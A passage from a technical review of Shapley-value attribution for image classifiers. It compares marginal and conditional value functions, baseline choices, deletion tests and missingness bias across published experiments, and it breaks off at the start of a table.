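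Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley Explainability on the Data Manifold*, illustrate the problem with an MNIST digit. They keep a coalition of its pixels and fill in the rest from other digits, as the marginal formula requires. Each resulting image splices two digits together, and a network trained on whole digits may respond to it in any way. They consider this the clearest reason to avoid marginal values.

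Yeh, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations*, give the example of a classifier that tends to label any image with many random black pixels "dog". In an extreme version, the dog score is 0.1 for an all-black image and 0.9 once any pixel of the photograph is visible. With a black baseline, the first pixel revealed adds 0.8 in every order and the rest add nothing. Each pixel comes first equally often, so every pixel of a dog photograph gets the same attribution, whatever it shows.

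Frye and colleagues also make a more general argument about models that agree on all realistic data. Realistic images occupy a small part of the space of possible images, and this part is called the data manifold. If an image has $n$ pixels but realistic images vary in only $d$ independent ways, then $n - d$ constraints tie the pixels together. Frye and colleagues show that the functions that match a given model everywhere on the manifold form a family with $n(n-d)$ dimensions. For a digit of 784 pixels that can vary in, say, 20 ways, that is about 600,000 dimensions. Every function in the family gets the same conditional values, but their marginal values can differ, as they do for $f = x_1$ and $g = x_2$. No test on real images can distinguish these functions, so Frye and colleagues consider it misleading to explain them differently. They recommend measuring how much a model depends on the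 information in a feature, whether or not its formula contains that feature.

The same paper works out what conditional values become for a perfect classifier, one whose output equals the true probability $p(y \mid x)$ of the label $y$ given the image. The conditional value function averages this output over all realistic ways of completing the visible part, and the average is the probability of the label given that part alone:

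$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[p(y \mid X) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr] = p(y \mid x_S).$$

When conditional Shapley values are averaged over the data, a pixel gets credit to the extent that it helps predict the label. Frye and colleagues checked this on survey data about drug use, with a model that predicted from ten yes-or-no answers whether someone had taken LSD. They trained a separate model for each of the 1,024 possible subsets of the answers and calculated Shapley values from the gains in accuracy. These values agreed with the averaged conditional values of the original model.

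This result is less useful to anyone inspecting a particular classifier, because two classifiers that are both close to perfect have nearly the same conditional heatmaps, however differently they work inside. The heatmaps mostly show which parts of a photograph indicate its label. Frye and colleagues also report a test against a known answer, using synthetic outliers, that favours conditional values.

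Someone can change a marginal Shapley explanation by altering how the model behaves on inputs outside the data distribution. Yeh and colleagues argue that even exact conditional Shapley values are vulnerable to such changes in regions where data are rare.

### Explaining the model or the data

Chen and colleagues (2020) accept the arguments for both marginal and conditional Shapley values and hold that the choice between them depends on the purpose. Marginal values are "true to the model" because they credit only the features the model uses, while conditional values are "true to the data" because they reflect the correlations among features. The paper gives one example of each.

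In the first example, a bank's customer wants to know why a model rejected a loan application. Chen and colleagues trained a logistic regression on records from LendingClub, a lending website, to predict which borrowers would default. For each applicant, they ranked the features by Shapley value and set them to their means one at a time, up to ten features. The predicted log odds of default fell much faster with the marginal ranking. This result is close to guaranteed, because setting a feature to its mean in a linear model lowers the log odds by exactly the feature's marginal value. The example still shows the problem with giving credit to unused features, since changing one of them doesn't help the applicant.

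The other example comes from cancer research, where the model is only a means of finding genes that influence the response to a drug. The data combined real measurements of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients with a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of them. Chen and colleagues fitted a Lasso regression, which tends to keep one feature from a correlated group and drop the others. Conditional values recovered more of the 40 genes than marginal values did at every point in the ranking, because they spread credit to the genes that the Lasso had dropped. Repeating the experiment with an Elastic Net suggests another solution. This regression spreads its weights across correlated features, so marginal values also spread the credit among them.

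Credit for an unused feature can be useful in a third situation, when a protected characteristic has been left out of the model. The credit could reveal that the model relies on substitutes for that characteristic. Chen and colleagues found credit of this kind in a linear model trained to predict five-year mortality without body mass index. Conditional values still gave credit to body mass index because it correlates with the features in the model. Chen and colleagues add that ordinary correlation analysis can also detect such substitutes.

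Kumar and colleagues object to both versions. They criticize conditional values because the results depend on which features count as players. Adding an exact copy of a feature as a player changes every feature's attribution, although the model's outputs on real data stay the same. The combined value of the original and the copy also differs from the original's value before the copy was added. Two auditors who listed different features could therefore publish different figures for the same model. An exact calculation would also need $2^d$ conditional distributions, one for each coalition.

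Kumar and colleagues begin their case against marginal values with a model that has three features, the third being the product of the other two. The marginal calculation keeps the first two and draws the third at random, so it nearly always runs the model on an impossible input. They conclude that Shapley values are unsuitable as a general measure of feature importance and advise against them except in narrow settings where the values have a clear interpretation. They also discuss a remedy that Frye and co-authors proposed earlier, which averages only over orders in which causes come before their effects. An exact copy that comes later in the causal order then gets no credit. Kumar and colleagues consider the remedy's dependence on causal knowledge a serious limitation.

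Yeh and colleagues try to combine the strengths of both. They propose a value function that accounts for the model's output and how likely the input is, and they prove that it is the only one that satisfies a new set of axioms. It doesn't satisfy all the axioms of Sundararajan and Najmi.

Recent papers have not settled whether to use marginal or conditional values. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) recommends marginal values for sparse models and conditional values for highly correlated inputs. That rule would favour conditional values for photographs, whatever the user wants to know. Under Chen and colleagues' rule, however, a user who wants to understand the classifier should choose marginal values. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) repeats the distinction from 2020 and calculates both kinds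 of value on US census data. Sarpong and Commey note that the value function is often the most important choice in Shapley-based attribution, and they want studies to report it.

Lee, Fonseca and Stoyanovich (2026), in *RelShap*, criticize both premises when one feature determines another. In their example, a model rejects a loan applicant aged 35, and the data include both age and a life stage determined by age. KernelSHAP combines the age of 35 with the life stage of a 63-year-old and ranks life stage as the main reason for the prediction, with an attribution of 0.2299. When Lee and colleagues force the life stage to match the age, its attribution is exactly zero and age becomes the main reason. Both calculations covered every coalition, so sampling error can't explain the difference. They object to conditional values because errors in the estimated distribution pass directly into the attributions.

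### From tables to pixels

Nearly all of these examples come from tables with a few columns. The Dummy axiom matters less for images because it rarely applies to them exactly. A model may completely ignore some features in a table, such as the seven in the diabetes data, but an image classifier usually responds at least slightly to every pixel. The transfer of credit that the axiom was meant to expose can still happen, since a pixel with a tiny effect can get a large conditional value from a neighbour with a large effect.

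The objection to impossible inputs is stronger for images than for tables with weakly correlated columns. In such a table, many spliced rows could belong to real people, but almost any splice of two photographs is visibly wrong, as is a photograph with half its pixels black.

Estimating the conditional distribution is also much harder for images. The linear-Gaussian formula needs a covariance for every pair of features, or about 11 billion for a colour photograph with 150,000 values. Averaging over matching training examples doesn't work either. Sundararajan and Najmi show that if every feature value in the example is unique in the data, the first feature added identifies the example and receives the entire attribution. Averaged over all orderings, the features then get equal attributions, whatever the model does. Images come close to this case because few training examples match an image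 on more than a few pixels. A second model therefore has to estimate the conditional distribution, and its errors also affect the heatmap.

The causal argument of Janzing and colleagues applies unchanged to images, since anyone can alter one pixel of a digital image and leave the rest. Remedies based on causal order don't apply, because pixels don't cause one another; their correlation comes from the objects and light in the scene. Remedies based on fixed rules, such as age determining life stage, don't apply either, because one pixel's value doesn't determine its neighbour's.

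The argument about models that agree on the data is less decisive than it looks, because a classifier may later be used on images unlike those it was trained on. The bird classifier and the water classifier agree on every training photograph but disagree about an egret on grass. A user worried about such failures wants to know which classifier is in use, and exact conditional values can't show this if bird and water always occur together. If the correlation is 0.9 instead of 1, the bird classifier gets 0.55 for the bird patch and 0.45 for the water patch, and the water classifier gets the reverse. The two then differ by only 0.1 at each patch, compared with 1 for marginal values. Only images that separate the bird from the water can distinguish the classifiers clearly, and the marginal calculation creates such images by masking. Whether that calculation gives the right answer depends on how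 the classifier responds to a bird surrounded by black squares or by part of another photograph.

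## Experiments that change the baseline and keep the classifier fixed

The formulas show that changing the baseline can change the heatmap, but they don't give the size of the change for a trained network and a real photograph. To measure it, researchers keep the classifier and photograph fixed and change only the baseline. Any change in the heatmap beyond random sampling error then comes from the baseline. Schut and colleagues ran the most detailed of these experiments, with five baselines on ResNet50. They first needed a faster way to estimate Shapley values than switching on one pixel at a time.

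### A faster estimate

Their algorithm switches the pixels on in random blocks and estimates Integrated Gradients within each block from a single gradient. With $k$ equal blocks, let $u^{(j)}$ be the image after the first $j$ blocks are on. For block $j$, the algorithm picks a random point on the straight line between $u^{(j-1)}$ and $u^{(j)}$ and computes the network's gradient there. Each pixel $i$ in the block receives

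$$(x_i - b_i)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\Bigl((1-z_j)\,u^{(j-1)} + z_j\,u^{(j)}\Bigr), \qquad z_j \sim U(0,1),$$

and the algorithm averages these amounts over many orders. One order takes $k$ gradient computations, however many pixels the image has.

The speedup grows with the size of the image. On Fashion MNIST, an order runs about 24 times faster with eight blocks than with single pixels. On ViT-B/16, a larger network that takes images of 384 by 384 pixels, an order takes 0.28 seconds with eight blocks and 6,064 seconds with single pixels. Schut and colleagues used 1,024 orders for each heatmap in their baseline experiments. At their measured speeds, that many orders on ResNet50 would take about four minutes per photograph with blocks and more than eight days with single pixels.

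A single draw can give an estimate far from the correct attribution. For example, suppose a network has one input, $x$, and outputs $x$ when it is positive and 0 otherwise. With the image at 1 and the baseline at −2, the attribution should be 1. The gradient is 0 along the first two thirds of the line from the baseline to the image and 1 along the rest. A single draw therefore gives 0 two times out of three and 3 otherwise, and many draws are needed for the average to approach 1.

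To check the estimates, Schut and colleagues compared them with nearly converged Shapley values for 40 Fashion MNIST images. They measured error as the squared distance between the two heatmaps divided by the squared size of the reference heatmap, so a perfect match scores 0 and a blank heatmap scores 1. With eight or more blocks, the error came very close to 0 after 10,000 orders. With one block, the method is Integrated Gradients, and the error stayed above 1.1, so on average its heatmaps were further from the Shapley values than a blank heatmap. The numbers from the many baseline experiments that used Integrated Gradients may therefore not carry over to Shapley values.

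There is no converged reference for the ImageNet networks. On ResNet50, the error relative to a 128-block estimate did not level off until 64 blocks, but the baseline experiments used only eight. These experiments therefore tested attributions closely related to Shapley values with a fixed baseline, and some of the remaining error comes from the small number of blocks.

### Five baselines for one toucan

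The test picture shows a toucan, which has a black region and an almost white one. Schut and colleagues computed its heatmap with five baselines:

- black;
- white;
- zero after normalisation, the rescaling that gives the training images a mean of zero, so this baseline is a flat image of roughly the average colour;
- noise, with every value drawn at random from the full range;
- blur, a copy of the photograph smoothed with a standard deviation of 25 pixels.

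ResNet50 gives the class "toucan" a probability below 0.5% on all five baselines. By the efficiency axiom, the totals of the exact attributions therefore differ by less than 0.005. The heatmaps still look different for each baseline, as the attributions did in the two-patch example with the black and mixed baselines.

One bird could be a special case, so Schut and colleagues also used 1,000 ImageNet photographs, one from each class. They computed heatmaps with each of the five baselines and ran a deletion test on each heatmap with each of the five as the replacement. These are the mean areas under the deletion curve for the Shapley estimates, where lower is better:

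| Attribution baseline | Deleted to black | Deleted to white | Deleted to zero | Deleted to noise | Deleted to blur |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Black | **0.011** | 0.183 | 0.128 | 0.055 | 0.160 |
| White | 0.172 | **0.011** | 0.097 | 0.027 | 0.120 |
| Zero | 0.090 | 0.070 | **0.014** | 0.013 | 0.035 |
| Noise | 0.046 | 0.020 | 0.018 | **0.005** | 0.037 |
| Blur | 0.074 | 0.060 | 0.027 | 0.017 | **0.016** |

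Scores are comparable only within a column, because some replacements lower the classifier's output faster than others (every heatmap scores low when the replacement is noise). In each column, the heatmap whose attribution baseline matches the replacement has the lowest (best) score. Black-baseline heatmaps score 0.011 when the test replaces deleted pixels with black and 0.183 when it replaces them with white. White-baseline heatmaps score 0.172 with black replacement and 0.011 with white.

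Schut and colleagues also ran a deletion test on the same photographs, replacing pixels in random order with the zero baseline, which scored 0.160. With the same replacement, black-baseline heatmaps scored 0.128, only a little better than random order, although they are excellent when the replacement is black.

Integrated Gradients shows the same pattern more weakly. Its black-baseline heatmaps score 0.031 when the test replaces deleted pixels with black and 0.080 when it replaces them with white. Matching the baseline to the replacement value isn't always best for this method, though. When the test sets deleted pixels to zero, the noise baseline scores better (0.049) than the zero baseline (0.060).

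### Why matching baselines score best

When the two baselines match, every image in the deletion test is also one of the coalitions in the Shapley calculation. Suppose that the pixels' contributions simply add up, so that $v(S) = v(\varnothing) + \sum_{i \in S} \phi_i$. After $k$ deletions, the output is

$$v(N) - \sum_{j=1}^{k} \phi_{(j)},$$

where $\phi_{(j)}$ is the attribution of the $j$-th pixel removed. Removing the largest attributions first makes this as small as possible at every step, so no other order gives a smaller area. In a real network the contributions interact and the guarantee disappears, but the attributions still measure the effect of the same replacement that the test makes.

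With a different replacement, this link breaks. Reduce the toucan to two pixels, a black one on its body ($x_1 = 0$) and a white one on its bib ($x_2 = 1$), and let the classifier be $f = (1 - x_1 + x_2)/2$. It outputs 1 for the picture and 0.5 for both an all-black and an all-white image. With a black baseline the body gets 0 and the bib 0.5. With a white baseline the body gets 0.5 and the bib 0. The deletion tests give:

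| Heatmap | Order of deletion | Outputs when deleting to black | Area | Outputs when deleting to white | Area |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Black baseline | bib, body | 1, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.67 | 1, 1, 0.5 | 0.83 |
| White baseline | body, bib | 1, 1, 0.5 | 0.83 | 1, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.67 |

The classifier relies equally on the dark body and the white bib. The heatmap with a black baseline misses the body, because replacing a black pixel with black changes nothing, and the one with a white baseline misses the bib for the same reason. A deletion test that uses the same colour as the baseline misses the same part. Both heatmaps are calculated correctly, and the deletion test can't show which heatmap is right, because the choice of replacement colour determines the result.

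The table of 1,000 photographs has the same limit. It is strong evidence that heatmaps are sensitive to the baseline, because the network and photographs are the same in every row. But determining which row best describes ResNet50 would require knowing independently which pixels the network uses.

Heatmaps made with a noise baseline hold up best when the replacement changes. Averaged over the four replacements that don't match the heatmap's baseline, they score 0.030, compared with 0.045 for blur, 0.052 for zero, 0.104 for white and 0.132 for black. A likely reason is that a noise image seldom matches a whole region of the photograph, so no large area loses its attribution at once. A user who has no reason to compare the photograph with a black image therefore has little reason to choose a black baseline, even though black-baseline heatmaps score very well when the replacement is also black.

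### Dark pixels in CIFAR-10

In their CIFAR-10 experiment comparing a black baseline with a background set of 1,000 random training images, Chen and colleagues also measured how much attribution dark pixels lose. They computed approximate Shapley values with DeepSHAP for a small network that classifies 75.56% of the test images correctly, then added up the absolute attribution at each grey level. Dark pixels were common in the images but received little of the attribution with the black baseline and a large amount with the background set. Chen and colleagues found the same bias in Integrated Gradients and in IME, an older method that estimates feature contributions by sampling.

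This bias follows from the formulas, so the experiment mainly shows that it is large enough to distort heatmaps in practice. The comparison replaces one black image with a thousand varied ones, so it doesn't separate the effect of colour from the effect of averaging. A third condition with a single photograph or a single grey image would have separated them. Chen and colleagues also judged by eye that the black parts of the pictures were important, which is plausible for a black animal on a pale background, but judging by eye doesn't measure what the network uses.

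Chen and colleagues' experiment on the mortality model compared older men with the general population and with one another, and its result resembles the matching pattern in the photographs. They scored the attributions by replacing features with the older men's average values, and the attributions from the older-male background did much better. They matched the background to the test deliberately because they wanted to know what distinguishes one older man from others, which is what the test measured.

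*Exploring the Explainability of SAR Target Classification Using Shap Method* (2024) compares zero, mean and random baselines for SHAP on synthetic aperture radar images, where brightness records how strongly a surface reflects the radar signal. Zero isn't a neutral value in these images either, because almost no signal returns from an object's radar shadow, and a classifier may use the shadow's shape.

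### Results for Integrated Gradients

Much of the earlier evidence concerns Integrated Gradients rather than Shapley values proper. The best-known example is *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020), an interactive article that used Inception V4, a network with over 80% accuracy on ImageNet. With a black baseline, the heatmap for a killer whale left out the black parts of the whale. When readers chose another baseline colour, the parts of that colour disappeared from the heatmap.

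Sturmfels and colleagues then tried baselines meant to avoid this blindness to pixels that match the baseline, but each had a drawback. A maximum-distance baseline sets every pixel to the permitted value furthest from its value in the picture. No pixel matches the baseline, but the baseline contains so much information about the picture that it hardly represents missing content. A blurred baseline favours fine detail. A noise image matches some pixels by chance, which leaves random gaps in the heatmap. Averaging over many noise images or training images fills these gaps, but the user then has to choose a distribution instead of a single baseline.

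Sturmfels and colleagues compared alternative baselines on 1,000 correctly classified images by replacing the top-ranked pixels with either the mean or a blurred copy. Heatmaps based on training images or uniform noise did better than most others. Those based on a blurred baseline did equally well when the test also replaced pixels by blurring. They left for future work whether a noise baseline would likewise improve if the test replaced pixels with noise. Schut and colleagues' 2026 table includes this test for ResNet50. With deletion to noise, Integrated Gradients scores best with a noise baseline, at 0.009, and next best with blur, at 0.039.

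A coarser test in the 2020 article gave a different result. Sturmfels and colleagues found the centre of mass of each heatmap and replaced the pixels in a box around it. All the baselines then did about equally well, and only slightly better than a heatmap of random noise. The object is usually near the middle of an ImageNet photograph, so almost any heatmap puts the box on or near the object, and the test can miss large differences between heatmaps.

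*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives more recent figures, for ResNet18 and 500 ImageNet images. The score is the area under the insertion curve minus the area under the deletion curve, so higher is better. The paper compares Integrated Gradients, which follows a straight path, with two variants that follow other paths. Guided Integrated Gradients changes the pixels with the smallest gradients first, and the paper's own spectral method adds coarse structure before fine detail.

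| Method | Zero | Mean colour | Blur |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.156 | 0.272 | 0.304 |
| Guided Integrated Gradients | 0.254 | 0.332 | 0.288 |
| Spectral Integrated Gradients | 0.345 | 0.325 | 0.314 |

(Kim and colleagues describe their zero image as black, whereas the zero baseline of Schut and colleagues has the average colour.)

Switching from a zero baseline to blur nearly doubles the score of Integrated Gradients and cuts the spectral method's advantage from 0.189 to 0.010. A published comparison of attribution methods can therefore depend heavily on a baseline that the researchers chose only because it was standard. No baseline is best for all three methods. Integrated Gradients scores highest with blur, the guided method with mean colour, and the spectral method with zero.

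Kim and colleagues conclude that their method is robust to the baseline because its scores vary by only 0.03 when the baseline changes. The scores are stable, but the heatmaps may not be, since two heatmaps can highlight different pixels and still get the same score. In the two-pixel toucan example, the matched heatmaps both score 0.67 but have no pixels in common.

### A contrary result from object detection

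Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2024), in *Explaining Object Detectors via Collective Contribution of Pixels*, used VX-CODE, a method that draws on Shapley values, to explain the detections of object detectors, which draw boxes around the objects in an image and classify each one. They hid patches either by setting them to zero or by blurring them, and the insertion and deletion curves were nearly identical. They concluded that the choice has no significant impact on their method.

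VX-CODE scores a masked image by how well it preserves the original detection. The score multiplies the overlap between the new box and the original one by the similarity of their class probabilities. The insertion version starts with an empty image and repeatedly adds the patch that most raises the score in combination with those already added. The deletion version removes patches from the full image in the same greedy way.

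This procedure explains much of the stability. The steps that select the patches also produce the curves that measure success, so Yamauchi and colleagues apparently used the same kind of filling to select patches and to test them. The corresponding cells in the ResNet50 table, on the diagonal, are also similar: 0.011 for black and white, 0.014 for zero and 0.016 for blur. The large differences appear when a heatmap made with one baseline is tested with another, so the diagonal alone would give the impression that the baseline hardly matters. The detector experiment didn't test one baseline with another.

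The greedy search also adapts to the filling. If blurring leaves a patch recognisable and hiding it has little effect, the algorithm chooses another patch whose removal has a larger effect. The selected patches can therefore change while the curve stays much the same. Yamauchi and colleagues compared the curves for the two fillings but not the heatmaps, so their result doesn't show whether the patches changed.

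Changing the filling can alter attributions to patches less than attributions to single pixels. VX-CODE divides the image into 8, 16 or 24 patches per side, depending on the size of the object. If the box covers no more than a fifth of the image, the algorithm considers only patches in or near it, so changing the filling can't move credit to distant parts of the background.

Yamauchi and colleagues make clear that VX-CODE doesn't estimate Shapley values. A Shapley value averages a patch's contribution over all orders, while VX-CODE searches greedily for one order in which the score changes as early as possible. The researchers also estimated ordinary Shapley values from 200 samples for 100 detections, and these did worse on the insertion and deletion tests. They compared fillings only for VX-CODE, which is good evidence that a method that optimises the test score directly can reach a similar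 score with either filling. But we can infer little from this comparison about how stable SHAP heatmaps are.

### Telling the baseline effect from other variation

Random sampling, which can also make two heatmaps of the same photograph differ, can't explain the pattern in the ResNet50 table. Integrated Gradients used 256 steps along a fixed line there, with no random orders, and its black and white heatmaps still did best on their own tests. The averages over 1,000 photographs are also fairly precise. For black-baseline Shapley heatmaps with deletion to white, 90% of the scores lie between 0.004 and 0.517, which suggests a standard error of about 0.005 on the mean of 0.183. The deletion curves add very little error, since increasing the number of points on each curve from 200 to 1,600 changed the mean by about 0.0002.

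For a single heatmap, the simplest check is to repeat the calculation with the same baseline and new random orders. Using more orders reduces the sampling error but does not remove the difference between a black and a white baseline. If two runs with a black baseline differ as much as a black-baseline run and a white-baseline run, the estimate needs more orders before the effect of the baseline can be judged.

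Background sets add another source of sampling error, because the set is usually a small sample from a larger collection. In the two-patch example with three black images for every white one, each patch's attributions average 0, with a standard deviation of 0.87. The standard error is 0.27 for a background set of 10 images, 0.09 for 100 and 0.03 for 1,000. A patch could easily appear to matter in one run and not in the next with 10 images, but its attribution is reliably close to zero with 1,000.

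The example also shows that adding images from the same collection brings the estimate closer to that collection's average, but the average itself depends on which collection is used. Sturmfels and colleagues used 500 samples for every baseline in their comparison and pointed out that a distribution of baselines usually needs more samples than a constant one. The heatmaps based on training images may therefore have been at a disadvantage in their tests, although they were among the best.

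Retraining changes the classifier. Two training runs on the same images can produce networks that agree on nearly every label but use different pixels, so a difference between their heatmaps may reflect a real difference between the networks. Sturmfels and colleagues note that accurate ImageNet networks with different architectures can have very different heatmaps. For the same reason, the numbers for ResNet50, ResNet18 and Inception V4 can't be combined into one estimate of the baseline effect. A test of whether retraining has changed what a classifier relies on should use the same baseline or background images for both versions, and enough random orders that repeated attributions agree.

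## How classifiers respond to masked images, and what this does to deletion tests

Only one of the $2^d$ classifier outputs in a Shapley calculation comes from the unmasked photograph. The rest come from masked images, as do nearly all the outputs in a deletion test. A classifier trained on whole photographs may respond to the mask itself as well as to the loss of the pixels it covers, and that response affects both the heatmap and the test meant to check it.

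### Missingness bias

In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022), Jain, Salman and colleagues named the shift in a classifier's predictions caused by the mask itself "missingness bias". Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff note in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks* (2024) that masking can push an ImageNet classifier towards particular classes, such as "checkerboard", depending on how the masked pixels are filled.

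*Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) gives a medical example. A classifier that sorts brain scans into three kinds of tumour and "no tumour" correctly finds the tumour in a complete scan. When black patches cover irrelevant parts of the same scan, the prediction changes to "healthy", although the tumour is still fully visible.

Sridhar and colleagues found the same drift towards "healthy" when they avoided masking the central patches, where a tumour is most likely to be. This suggests that the drift is not only a reasonable response to random masks that happen to cover the tumour.

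They measure the bias with a formula from Jain and colleagues. Let $p_c$ be the share of whole images that the classifier assigns to class $c$, and $q_c$ the share of masked images. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of shares:

$$\sum_c q_c \,\ln\frac{q_c}{p_c}.$$

The measure is zero if masking leaves the shares unchanged. If each of four classes has a quarter of the unmasked scans, and masking raises "no tumour" to 52% and lowers the others to 16% each, the measure is about 0.17. It compares only totals, so it misses errors that cancel out. If masking wrongly switched ten scans from "tumour" to "healthy" and ten others from "healthy" to "tumour", the measure would still be zero.

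The bias can give most of the attribution to irrelevant patches. In a simple example, a scan has 16 patches, one of which shows the tumour, and the whole scan gets a tumour score of 0.96. Blacking out the tumour patch lowers the score by 0.30, and each blacked-out patch, including that one, lowers it by a further 0.04. The tumour patch therefore gets an attribution of 0.34. The other 15 get 0.04 each, which adds up to 0.60, or 64% of the total attribution, even though they contain no evidence of the tumour. These are the correct Shapley values for a black baseline, since the classifier does respond to black patches in this way. But a doctor would be wrong to conclude from them that the classifier had found evidence of a tumour all over the scan.

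### Dropping patches instead of filling them

A convolutional network slides small filters over a grid of pixels and needs a value at every position. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and turns each one into a token, a list of numbers that also encodes the patch's position. Its attention layers accept any number of tokens, so one can leave out the hidden patches instead of filling them with a replacement colour.

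In *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025) report that Jain and colleagues found that dropping tokens represents missing content better than filling does. They use token dropping to look for watermarks and other irrelevant cues, removing one of a transformer's 196 tokens at a time and recording how far its confidence in the correct class falls. The Shapley formula gives this fall a weight of 1/196, and the remaining weight goes to comparisons in which more patches are missing.

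Kang and colleagues argue that an image with a token removed is still a natural input for the model. This is plausible when 195 of 196 tokens remain, but a typical coalition in a Shapley calculation lacks about half of them, and ordinary training doesn't include such short inputs.

Blücher and colleagues compared token dropping with several ways of filling the gaps. Filling them with a diffusion model, which generates plausible image content for the hidden region, matched token dropping most closely. The two methods had similar effects on the probability of the original class and on the transformer's internal features. Because they work so differently, Blücher and colleagues count the agreement in favour of diffusion filling. The agreement is encouraging, but both methods could still share an error.

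A network's training, as well as its type, affects how it responds to masked images. Blücher and colleagues also tested two versions of ResNet50, one with standard training and one with a modern procedure that used elaborate alterations to the training images. When flat patches of the mean colour covered much of a picture, the standard version soon stopped predicting the correct class. The other version still predicted it with confidence, apparently because it had learned in training to ignore uninformative patches. People can't tell by looking at a masked image whether a given network will handle it well.

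### Correcting the outputs

Retraining a network on masked images is expensive, and it is impossible for users who can't alter the model. Sridhar and colleagues argue that the bias is often superficial, and that a small correction to the outputs can remove most of it. Their method, MCal, leaves the network as it is. It takes the vector $z$ of raw class scores and computes

$$R(z) = Wz + b.$$

Sridhar and colleagues choose the matrix $W$ and the vector $b$ so that the corrected output for a masked image matches the class that the classifier predicts for the whole image. The fitting problem is convex, so any minimum the algorithm reaches is global. Four classes require fitting 20 numbers, but a thousand would require about a million, and they warn of overfitting when there are so many. Because the bias depends strongly on how much of the image is hidden, they recommend a separate correction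 for each masking fraction.

They tested the method on brain scans, chest X-rays and microscope images of breast tissue, using vision transformers and black patches. On one of these datasets, the missingness bias was:

| Approach | Missingness bias |
| --- | --- |
| No correction | 0.170 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.165 |
| Transformer altered to ignore hidden patches | 0.150 |
| Mean colour instead of black | 0.097 |
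| MCal | 0.009 |

Temperature scaling divides all the class scores by one number, which can't change the predicted class, so the gap between 0.170 and 0.165 is presumably random variation. The altered transformer is barely better than no correction, which counts against the idea that ignoring patches removes the bias by itself. Retraining on masked images did best on the brain scans, with a bias of 0.0007. Sridhar and colleagues found that MCal often beat retraining elsewhere. They suspect this is because it uses a separate correction for each masking fraction, since a single correction for all fractions usually did worse than retraining.

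SHAP and LIME also scored better on sufficiency with the corrected brain-scan classifier. Sufficiency measures how much confidence the classifier loses when only the top-ranked patches are kept. The improvement is weak evidence for better heatmaps, because the test blacks out the remaining patches and the correction is meant to limit the damage that black patches do. The score would improve even if the ranking of patches stayed the same. In the example heatmaps, which are more relevant, LIME assigned less importance to patches at the border of the scan after the correction. Removing the bias would have this effect in the 16-patch case above.

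A heatmap made with MCal explains the classifier and its correction together. The correction's target is the prediction for the whole image, so it also moves the value function towards a conditional one. Surrogate models trained on masked images do this more thoroughly. All the image experiments used medical datasets with few classes, and Sridhar and colleagues accept that a linear correction may not be enough for other types of model.

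### How recognisable each filling leaves the picture

Blücher and colleagues compared five ways of filling hidden superpixels in ImageNet photographs:

| Filling | Content of the hidden region |
| --- | --- |
| Mean | the average colour of the dataset |
| Training image | the same region of a random training image |
| Histogram | one colour drawn from those in the picture |
| Telea inpainting | colours continued from the surrounding pixels |
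| Diffusion | generated content that fits the visible pixels |

(Telea inpainting is the `inpaint_telea` option in the SHAP library.)

They then hid superpixels in random order and recorded the probability of the class the model had predicted for the whole picture. Their reference-out-of-model-scope score, written $R$ here, is the average of the resulting probability curve. A high value counts as good, despite the name, because it means the model can still use what remains of the picture. The calculation needs no heatmap, and $R$ is also the score a random heatmap would get in a deletion test.

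Diffusion filling consistently gave the highest $R$. Filling with pieces of training images made the probability fall steeply, although each piece is a natural photograph, because the visible and inserted parts are evidence for different classes. Marginal Shapley values use this second kind of filling, so the objection to impossible inputs applies in real networks as well as in theory.

Mean, histogram and training-image fillings worked better with a few large superpixels, while Telea inpainting and diffusion worked better with many small ones, which are easier to fill in from their surroundings.

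The shape of the masked regions mattered less than the filling. Blücher and colleagues compared squares, superpixels and the outlines that the Segment Anything Model draws around whole objects. Object outlines raised $R$ for the three simple fillings, probably because a flat, bird-shaped patch still reveals that there was a bird. They lowered $R$ for inpainting and diffusion, which blended such shapes poorly into their surroundings. The choice of filling affected $R$ most, ahead of the number of superpixels and the choice of model.

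### Removing the least important pixels first

Deletion tests can also run in reverse, removing the pixels with the lowest attributions first. If the heatmap is good, the output should stay high for as long as possible. This reversed test uses the same images as an insertion test, in the opposite order, so the area under the curve is the same.

Blücher and colleagues ran both versions of the test on 100 ImageNet photographs. Their 40 set-ups combined the five fillings, four numbers of superpixels from 25 to 5,000 and the two versions of ResNet50. In each set-up, they ranked five attribution methods and a random heatmap. The 40 set-ups produced 17 different rankings when they removed the most important superpixels first, and 23 when they removed the least important first. Someone promoting a method could therefore choose the set-up in which it did best. When $R$ was low, the random heatmap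 consistently outperformed established methods.

They trace part of the disagreement to how much a heatmap can improve on random order in each test. Let $D$ be the deletion area, $I$ the insertion area, and $R$ the area that random order gives in either test. The improvement is at most $R$ in the deletion test, because $D$ can't fall below zero, and at most $1-R$ in the insertion test, because $I$ can't exceed one. If flat patches quickly destroy the prediction and $R$ is 0.1, even a perfect heatmap can improve on random order by at most 0.1 in the deletion test. The differences between methods then become small and their ranking unstable. When $R$ is high, the insertion test has the same problem.

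Adding the two improvements cancels $R$:

$$(R - D) + (I - R) = I - D.$$

Blücher and colleagues call this the symmetric relevance gain. It is zero for a random heatmap and can't exceed 1, whatever the filling. It reduced the number of different rankings across the 40 set-ups to seven, which mostly disagreed about neighbouring or low-ranked methods. The scores also varied less. For layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output backwards through the network's layers, the variance across the set-ups was 0.0005 for the symmetric score, compared with 0.011 and 0.013 for the one-sided scores.

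### Shapley heatmaps under different fillings

The 40 set-ups didn't include Shapley values, which would have taken too long to compute for thousands of superpixels. Blücher and colleagues tested them separately with 25 superpixels on the standard ResNet50. For each filling in the test, this table gives the loss in symmetric score when the Shapley calculation used another filling instead of the matching one:

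| Shapley filling | Test: mean | Test: training image | Test: histogram | Test: Telea |
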